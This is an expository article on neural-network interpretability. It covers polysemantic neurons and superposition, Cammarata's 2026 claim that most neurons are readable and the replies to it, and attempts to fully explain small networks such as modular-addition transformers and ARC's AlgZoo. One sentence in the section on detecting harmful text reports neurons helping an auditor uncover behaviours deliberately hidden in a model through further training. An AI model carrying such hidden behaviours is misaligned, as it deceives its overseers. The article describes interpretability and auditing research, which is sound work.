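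In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that scored highest along random directions in the space of activations. They found that the images for random directions shared a visible theme about as often as those for single units, for both handwritten digits and photographs. They suggested that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

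A small example shows how a mixture of units can look meaningful. Suppose one unit responds to white things and another to round things. A white rabbit gives activations of 3 and 1, a wheel gives 1 and 3, and a snowball gives 3 and 3. Along the direction (0.71, 0.71) the rabbit and the wheel both score 2.8 and the snowball scores 4.3. The top images for this direction would be snowballs, golf balls and pearls, which have an obvious theme, although no unit is devoted to it. A clear theme among the top images is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a special direction. (It's also possible that people can find a theme in almost any set of similar images.)

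There is, however, a mathematical reason to expect units to matter. The non-linear function acts on each unit separately, so it treats the unit axes differently from other directions. If two ReLU units have totals of 1 and −1, their activations are 1 and 0. Rotating the point (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Reordering or rescaling ReLU units can leave a network's function unchanged, as described earlier, but rotating them generally can't. This may lead training to line features up with units, but doesn't guarantee it.

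### The cat-and-car neuron

The most influential example of a neuron that doesn't stand for a single thing comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), even though *Zoom In* argued that most neurons in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) were understandable. It made a detailed case for the network's curve detectors, for example, with seven kinds of evidence, including how later neurons used the detectors' output.

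But a neuron labelled 4e:55 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated inputs. The feature visualisations of 4e:55 showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, so they concluded that the neuron was responding to several separate things and "not some subtle shared feature".

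Polysemantic neurons make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and a researcher can't examine them separately.

*Zoom In* also suggested how such neurons might arise. In one circuit, the network seemed to detect a car and then spread that information over a group of neurons that mainly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They supposed that the network stored more features than it had neurons by having several features share the same neurons.

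### Five features in two units

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this sharing can work, using networks small enough to draw. Suppose a network must pass on five features, each either present (1) or absent (0), through a hidden layer of only two units. It can assign each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with the five arrows spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a regular pentagon. The hidden activations are the sum of the arrows for whichever features are present:

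h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + x₄v₄ + x₅v₅

To recover feature j, the next layer measures how far h points along that feature's arrow, adds a bias and applies ReLU:

yⱼ = max(0, vⱼ·h + b)

When only feature 1 is present, its reading before the bias is 1. Its two neighbours have readings of cos 72°, or 0.31, although neither is present. The other two features have readings of cos 144°, or −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 reduces the neighbours' readings to zero, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Only feature 1 still has a nonzero reading, 0.69, and multiplying by 1.45 would restore it to 1.

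The method can fail when several features are present together. These are the five readings after the bias and ReLU, without the final multiplication:

| Features present | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present, the network's output shows both. When features 1 and 3 are present, the output shows only feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. When all five are present, their arrows cancel exactly, so the hidden layer is the same as if none were.

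This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, the shared code gives the wrong set of features for only about 1 in 2,000 inputs. A network that gave each hidden unit one feature and ignored the other three would miss a feature in about 3 per cent of inputs. But if each feature is present half the time, the shared code gives the wrong set for half of all inputs.

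Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

The hidden units in the pentagon are polysemantic. One of them has activations of 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95 for the five features. If feature 2 were cat faces and feature 3 car fronts, a researcher looking for the inputs that most excite this unit would find both. The pairing would be arbitrary, because the network would work just as well with the features assigned to different corners of the pentagon.

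The toy case shows that superposition is possible and sometimes worthwhile, but not that 4e:55 is an example of it. The hidden units in the toy case are also linear, so the whole pentagon could be rotated without changing the output, and the unit axes have no special status.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, the features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons. In a layer with two neurons and two features, features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) don't interfere, but the first neuron responds equally to both.

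Superposition nevertheless became the standard explanation, and it led many groups to turn from single neurons to sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful directions. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as the most natural computational unit of a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, with some success, to the early layers of the network where the problem began. They split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and found curve detectors for angles that no single neuron had seemed to cover.

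### A new reading of the old examples

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew its two best-known examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the examples and that most neurons can be understood directly.

Cammarata now thinks that 4e:55 detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports that pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. The earlier mistake arose because the training set contains so many cats and dogs that ordinary activation maximisation tended to add whiskers and fur to its pictures, and researchers took these for what the neuron detected.

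The researchers reached the new reading by changing their method in two ways. They adjusted the regulariser so that the optimised image stayed close to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and they looked at what inhibits the neuron most, whereas earlier work had mainly looked at what excites it. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) adds that Cammarata examined the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons, the kind of evidence Lehky and Sejnowski had asked for.

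The inhibiting images are the most useful part of this evidence. A cat face and a car front share many features besides a V, such as symmetry and a pair of bright round spots, but few of these would also explain why flames excite the neuron and wheels inhibit it. The V less obviously explains cat legs, which were also on the original list. A direct test would show the network plain drawings of Vs, and then cat faces with the pointed outline removed but the eyes and whiskers left in.

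The circuit used to introduce superposition also has a new explanation. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera squarely and has matching sides. This can be true of both cars and dogs, so there is an ordinary reason for information about a car to pass through these neurons before it reaches the neurons that recognise cars. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the particular combination in which the car was supposedly hidden, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

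Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the network's design. With newer design features, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable. These figures depend on people's judgements, though, and Colin and colleagues found with DINOv2 that people's confidence that they understand a feature can be misleading. A count of neurons that look interpretable should therefore be accompanied by a test of whether people can predict how those neurons respond.

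Cammarata tried to force superposition to appear by cutting a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. The ten neurons became broader versions of the originals, not the mixtures of unrelated features we would expect if a network combines such features when it runs out of neurons. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

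This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always produce arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because the toy case predicts that features will share neurons only when they are sparse, and curves are common in photographs. A layer that handled rare objects would be a harder test.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one feature and extends step by step to related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only that the neuron responded to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

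Under superposition, a researcher who knows that a neuron responds to cats can infer almost nothing about what else it responds to, because any other rare feature might share the neuron. Under recursive generalisation, the other inputs should be related to cats in some way, and the researcher can look for the link.

As an illustration, 高 describes a neuron that responds first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things, a dog in a field of flowers and finally green broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but a patient researcher could connect most pairs of objects with such a chain. The steps count as evidence only if they are observed in the right order during training. Cammarata reports following neurons through training, including the least legible ones in a retrained InceptionV1, and finding that they came to respond to related things.

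### Counting clean neurons

Cammarata gives rough figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. About 90 per cent of what the essay calls neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In these models a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, like the bilinear units described earlier, except that one sum, the gate, first goes through a smooth curve called SiLU:

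a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),  SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the gate's sum is 2, SiLU gives 1.76. The activation is then 2.64 if the other sum is 1.5, and −2.64 if it is −1.5. Positive and negative activations have opposite effects on later layers, so there is good reason to examine them separately. But examining them separately also makes the count more generous, because a neuron that responded positively to cats and negatively to cars would count as two clean poles, although most people would say it does two things.

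The result also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. Suppose that, out of 1,000 passages, ten about the ship activate it at 8 or more, 40 about voyages and engines activate it at 2 or 3, and the rest barely activate it. A cut-off at half the maximum activation includes only the passages about the *Titanic*, while a cut-off at the top 5 per cent of passages includes 50, 40 of which are about something else.

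Cammarata admits all this and describes the 90 per cent as a rough indication, included because early readers of the essay felt lost without a number. It can't be compared directly with older figures. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. As DeepTech深科技 notes, the two projects studied different models, used different tools and applied different standards for what counts as a single function. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from better tools.

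The essay also reports a more informative test of 200 randomly chosen neurons. AI agents used a description of each neuron to write new text that should activate it, and similar text that should not (near misses). Where the test could be properly assessed, 76 per cent of the passages meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, and 11 per cent of the near misses also activated it. The near misses matter because a vague description covers more inputs than a precise one. If a neuron responded only to the *Titanic*, the description "famous ships" would correctly predict its response to every passage about the *Titanic*, but a passage about the *Lusitania* might show that the description is too broad.

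### What happens when the weak activations go

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026) reports more detailed measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token.

To find out how much of the activity matters, they first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top or bottom 3 per cent of its range.

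This supports describing neurons by their strong activations, a practice that earlier sections gave reasons to doubt for image networks. But it applies to the average over ordinary text, and a weak activation that matters only in one rare situation would hardly change that average.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes". Two activations belong to the same mode if similar earlier neurons cause them and the later layers use them in a similar way, even if the texts look different. This defines what a neuron does partly by its projective field. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more effect than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

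They tested written descriptions of the neurons in three ways. In one test, a second model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In another, AI agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test was the most demanding because it measured whether a description was good enough to replace the neuron. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. In the range of strong activations, these guesses lowered the loss by 73 per cent as much as perfect guesses would have.

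The 95 per cent is weaker evidence for the descriptions than it seems. If a neuron is active in 100 out of 100,000 passages, a judge who is right 95 per cent of the time about both active and inactive passages would find 95 of the active ones but also wrongly pick out 4,995 others. Random text is also an easy comparison, since it rarely resembles what activates the neuron. The near misses in Cammarata's test and the 73 per cent repair are better evidence of how precise the descriptions are.

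### What a neuron adds to the output

Lehky and Sejnowski's argument applies particularly well to language models. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe what a neuron adds as

activation × w

where w is a list of outgoing weights that stays fixed after training. Many different texts may activate the neuron, but it can only ever add more or less of the same vector, or subtract it.

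In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore judged neurons by what they contribute to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, helps produce the word "John" in two unrelated facts. One concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and the other the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John at all. From the input side, software security and the New Testament look like a typical polysemantic mixture, but on the output side the neuron has one simple effect. (Its activation is negative in these cases, so it pushes towards "John" by subtracting its vector.)

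Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept the same meaning.

Shone and Dunlap's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things. The first concerns what a neuron contributes on a single occasion. By that measure the John neuron stands for a single thing, because it adds one thing each time, whatever activated it. But predicting when it will be active still requires a description that covers both hackers and evangelists. Whether it represents one concept or two depends on whether the concept is a name or a person, which can't be determined from the weights.

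### Which text, and how many neurons

What a neuron appears to represent can depend on the text researchers use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT could share one clear theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. Either theme would have looked convincing to someone who had only that dataset.

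testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, applies the same concern to the Goodfire results. People want to understand a network's internals partly to anticipate how it will behave in situations nobody has tried, and good predictions on familiar text don't establish that. The reply asks for tests on gibberish, on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, on the odd tokens that make models misbehave and on malicious prompts. It also proposes a sensible minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict more about the model's behaviour than simply reading the prompt does.

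inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found how many neurons they had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still went up about twentyfold. The number rose with size in all four families of dense models, meaning models without experts:

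| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The original figure also leaves something out. Tigges and colleagues removed activations only from the experts that the router chooses, and left alone a further "shared" expert that is active for every token. Including its neurons raises the share that their rule keeps from about 8 per cent to about 18 per cent. (Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12 per cent.)

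The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent only tokens from computer code to a certain expert, a neuron there could seem to specialise in code without distinguishing code from anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. The researchers haven't yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and they haven't tested the 90 per cent estimate.

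### From neurons to behaviour

Other critics question how much would follow even if most neurons were readable. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports three such reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, which doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

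If each of the 286,000 neurons that matter for a single token in Gemma 3 had a correct ten-word description, the full list would be nearly three million words long, and it would not cover how the neurons affect one another. A useful explanation would have to group the neurons or leave most of them out, and the descriptions alone don't show how to do that.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which fits the view that networks spread their knowledge widely. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is somewhat encouraging, because a researcher might be able to summarise a large group of neurons by what they have in common.

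The researchers also tried using neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects did this better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model by further training.

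## Has any small network been fully understood?

Cammarata's critics had large models in mind. In a small network, researchers can try to explain every part, and several groups have tried. Whether they succeeded depends on the standard for an explanation. The loosest standard requires only naming the algorithm that the network follows. A stricter one requires predicting which inputs the network will get wrong. The strictest requires calculating the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Researchers have named the algorithm, with good evidence, for a network with more than 200,000 weights, but one group that applies the strictest standard has not yet met it for a network with 432 weights.

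### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

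Each number is a separate input, so nothing tells the network that 5 comes after 4. The network learns a list of 128 values for each number, called its embedding. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings place the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, and its embedding contains the cosine and sine of that angle. The network then adds the angles of the two inputs, α and β, using two identities from school trigonometry:

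cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines −0.87 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is an angle of 30°, the position of 1. The output layer scores each candidate by the cosine of its distance from 30°. The candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

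If the 113 numbers were placed in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is too close. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, on which neighbouring numbers lie far apart. If the five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score −2.0.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network, because finding circles in its embeddings does not show that it uses them. This table gives the loss after each change. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

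| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The network performed better when the researchers removed everything outside the proposed algorithm, and worse than guessing when they removed the algorithm itself. Few explanations of any network have passed a test like this. It shows that the network contains the algorithm and relies on it, but not that the explanation is complete. The formulas fitted the other 79 units less well, and the researchers measured the loss by running the network on its inputs rather than deriving it from the weights.

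The explanation also showed that the network was already shifting from memorised answers to using the five frequencies between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. Accuracy jumped later, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock and show that networks often learn something else. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which combines information from different parts of the input. The other had fixed attention, so it could only add the two embeddings and pass the result to its ReLU units. Both networks reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles, so from their embeddings alone they would seem to work the same way.

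The clock algorithm needs products such as cos α cos β, which attention can compute. The network with fixed attention instead uses the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 on a clock face, this point is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15° around the centre. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 on a clock face, it is (−0.93, −0.25), on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Every sum has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

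To merge the two halves of a line, the network needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can compute, as in the earlier unit that responded to any difference between two pixels. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then doubles the angle, turning 15° into 30°. (It is a rough approximation, giving 0.71 here instead of 0.87, and the trained network uses a more complicated one.)

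The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock does not. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The two algorithms therefore score a candidate c differently, with w = 2πk/59:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

These formulas predict different errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs at certain distances and to 32.8 per cent overall. With three circles it rose to 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention did not fail at particular distances, and it reached 100 per cent with three circles.

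For the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle. The clock formula explained 75 per cent, although it was the wrong algorithm. A good fit is therefore weak evidence unless someone has also tried a rival explanation.

Zhong and colleagues moved networks from one algorithm to the other by adjusting how much of its learned attention each network could use. Some networks in between may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in these experiments formed circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others placed the numbers on lines or twisted curves, and the researchers left the algorithms behind these for later work. An explanation of how one network adds may therefore not apply to another, even if both add perfectly.

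*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that all these networks use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. For example, only 1 leaves a remainder of 1 both times. The primes 59 and 113 have no smaller divisors to use in this way, but each circle can still narrow the answer down to a roughly evenly spaced set of candidates, and several circles together leave only one. This description covers both the clock and the pizza only because it is less specific. It doesn't predict that a network will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

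Multiplication looked harder to unify with addition. Networks that multiply modulo a prime also grok, but earlier analyses had found every frequency in them instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to those analyses listing the numbers in the order that suits addition. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat. If the numbers go round the circle in that order, multiplying them means adding their positions. The numbers 4 and 5 are at positions 4 and 5, counting from 0. These add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and the number at position 3 is 6. This matches 4 × 5 = 20, which is 6 modulo 7. When the researchers analysed the networks in this order, they found only a few frequencies.

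### Rearranging objects

Modular addition is one example of a group operation. Another is combining any two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects by doing one after the other, which gives the same result as some single rearrangement. The order of the two can change the result, so a circle is no longer enough to represent the operation.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with a generalised clock. The network assigns each rearrangement a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. (Mathematicians call this a representation of the group, which is unrelated to the senses of the word discussed earlier.) Each candidate's score is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

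M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹

If the matrices are rotations, the trace is twice the clock's score. If they are tables of 0s and 1s that record where each object goes, the trace counts the objects that the candidate puts in the right place. With five objects, the correct answer scores 5 and a candidate with two objects swapped scores 3.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects. They argued instead that the hidden units sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to position 2.

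A simplified case shows how this could work without multiplying matrices. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the first object to position p, and the second moves whatever is in position q to position 3. The first object ends up in position 3 only if p = q. The network can look up p and q separately, because each depends on only one input, and two ReLU units can compute |p − q|. The output layer subtracts this from the score of every candidate that puts the first object in position 3. If the network does the same for every object and position, every candidate except the right answer has its score reduced.

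These explanations are hard to tell apart by looking for patterns in the activations. Whether a rearrangement moves the first object to position 2 is both a question of coset membership and an entry in the rearrangement's matrix of 0s and 1s, so someone looking for matrices in a network that uses cosets would find parts of them.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used a different test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a project from the research training programme MATS. They asked whether an explanation makes it easier to prove that the network is accurate. Running the network on all 14,400 input pairs proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but a correct explanation should allow a shorter proof.

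Such a proof can compare the network with an idealised version that follows the explanation exactly. The ideal version treats all rearrangements alike, so a few checks cover every pair. Suppose the right answer always wins by at least 2.0 in the ideal version, and we can prove from the weights that each of the real network's scores is within 0.9 of the ideal one. Then the right answer must win by at least 0.2 in the real network. If we could only prove a bound of 1.1, the proof would fail, even if the network never made a mistake.

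Wu and colleagues found structure that the earlier explanations had missed and used it to partly reconcile them. For rearrangements of five objects, their proof ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The guarantee covers every input, so it is a better reason to prefer the new explanation than a closer fit would be. The failures on the other 55 per cent of networks are less informative, because the explanation may not apply to them or the proof may allow for larger deviations than actually occur.

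### A hidden rule for labelling digits

In all these cases the researchers knew what task the network had learned. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two trained networks and challenged others to work out the rules he had used to label the training data. The first was a small image network that sorted MNIST digits into two classes. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes how Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it.

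The rule compared each image with a particular picture of a 1 and with the negative of that picture. An image went into one class if it clearly matched either picture, and into the other class if it fell in between. In effect, the rule depended on how much of the digit's ink lay on the 1.

This solution relied less on reading the weights than the word "mechanistic" might suggest. Casper had supplied the picture of the 1 as a hint and said the rule was simple. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran the network on real digits, studied how the activations near the output were arranged, and only later tested their idea by intervening on the network. They recovered the rule, but the network matched it on only about 96 per cent of test images, and the rule can't explain the network's output on the rest.

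Casper's second network was a transformer, and he marked it as solved with an asterisk. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find the labelling rule but made a strong case that finding it was impractical. The network seemed to label inputs by interpolating between nearby training examples, so it may never have learned the rule, in which case even a perfect explanation of the network would not reveal it.

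### Finding the second-largest number

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, responds to the debate over whether to pursue complete explanations. It is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Even the largest has only about a ninth as many parameters as Sanderson's digit classifier.

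The centre's researchers have spent the most time on networks that find the second-largest number in a sequence and report its position. These are recurrent networks, which take in one number at a time and update their hidden units after each:

new h = ReLU(W × old h + u × x)

Here h is the list of hidden activations, x is the next number, and W and u are learned weights. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position.

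With two numbers and two hidden units, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. In a version the researchers built themselves, u is (1, −1) and W has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The hidden units start at zero. For the sequence 3, 5, they are (3, 0) after the 3 and (2, 0) after the 5. In general they end at max(0, x₂ − x₁) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), so the first unit is on if the second number is larger. The output weights then give the first position a score of 2 and the second −2, so the network outputs the first position, which is correct because 3 is the second-largest number.

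The Alignment Research Center judges an explanation by whether it gives an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights. Such an estimate is "mechanistic" if it does not generalise from examples, though Winer (2026) concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the centre has no clear definition of the term. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour will resemble observed behaviour. The rule also applies to the parts of a network, so an estimate cannot rely on a correlation between two neurons observed on 100 samples.

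For full understanding, the estimate must also pass a test called surprise accounting. Every yes-or-no check of the weights that could have gone either way adds one bit of surprise, and any remaining uncertainty about the accuracy adds more. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network during training. This prevents a long list of the network's properties from counting as an explanation.

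The trained network with two hidden units has ten parameters and makes about one error in 13,000. The researchers rescaled its hidden units, which leaves its function unchanged, and then divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network is linear. In four regions, simple comparisons of the weights show that the answer is always right. In the other two, the network compares the two numbers using coefficients that agree to within one part in 2,048, and this mismatch accounts for the errors. The analysis takes about 40 bits and predicts the measured error rate almost exactly. The researchers think training plausibly used as many bits, but they have not measured this.

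They could do this only because there were just six regions. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so checking them one by one soon takes more bits than the weights contain.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Trained accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | almost 100% | 100% | yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less |
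| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | no |

For the network with 32 parameters, the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was about as efficient as running the network on random sequences and counting the errors (sampling). They are less sure that it passes the surprise test.

### The network with 432 parameters

The network with ten numbers and 16 hidden units has too many regions for this approach, so the researchers looked for features instead. They found that unit 2 approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and that unit 4 stores how far the latest number exceeds it. After the network receives 3 and then 7, the two units have activations of 3 and 4. If the next number is 5, they become 7 and 0. Three more units help to calculate the largest number when one input is left out, which is useful because leaving out the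 largest gives the second largest.

Five units are understood in detail, but most of the remaining 11 have dense connections that are harder to interpret. The researchers also built their own network on the same principle, with 22 hidden units, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to units in their version, so its accuracy does not establish that the trained network uses the same algorithm.

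The challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling can. With 1,000 random sequences, sampling typically gets within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. Without any analysis, the estimate would be 10 per cent, since there are ten positions to choose from. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, the test averages over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

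Two readers described their attempts in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the activations of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation. This reader had only a partial idea of how the weights produce this behaviour, and had not looked at large parts of the network.

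Keane found that the hidden activations follow a spiral as the sequence advances. The output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position, somewhat like the clock algorithm, which stores numbers as angles. An offset about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. Switching off almost any unit badly damaged accuracy, but the network made no errors when Keane set every number except the two largest to zero.

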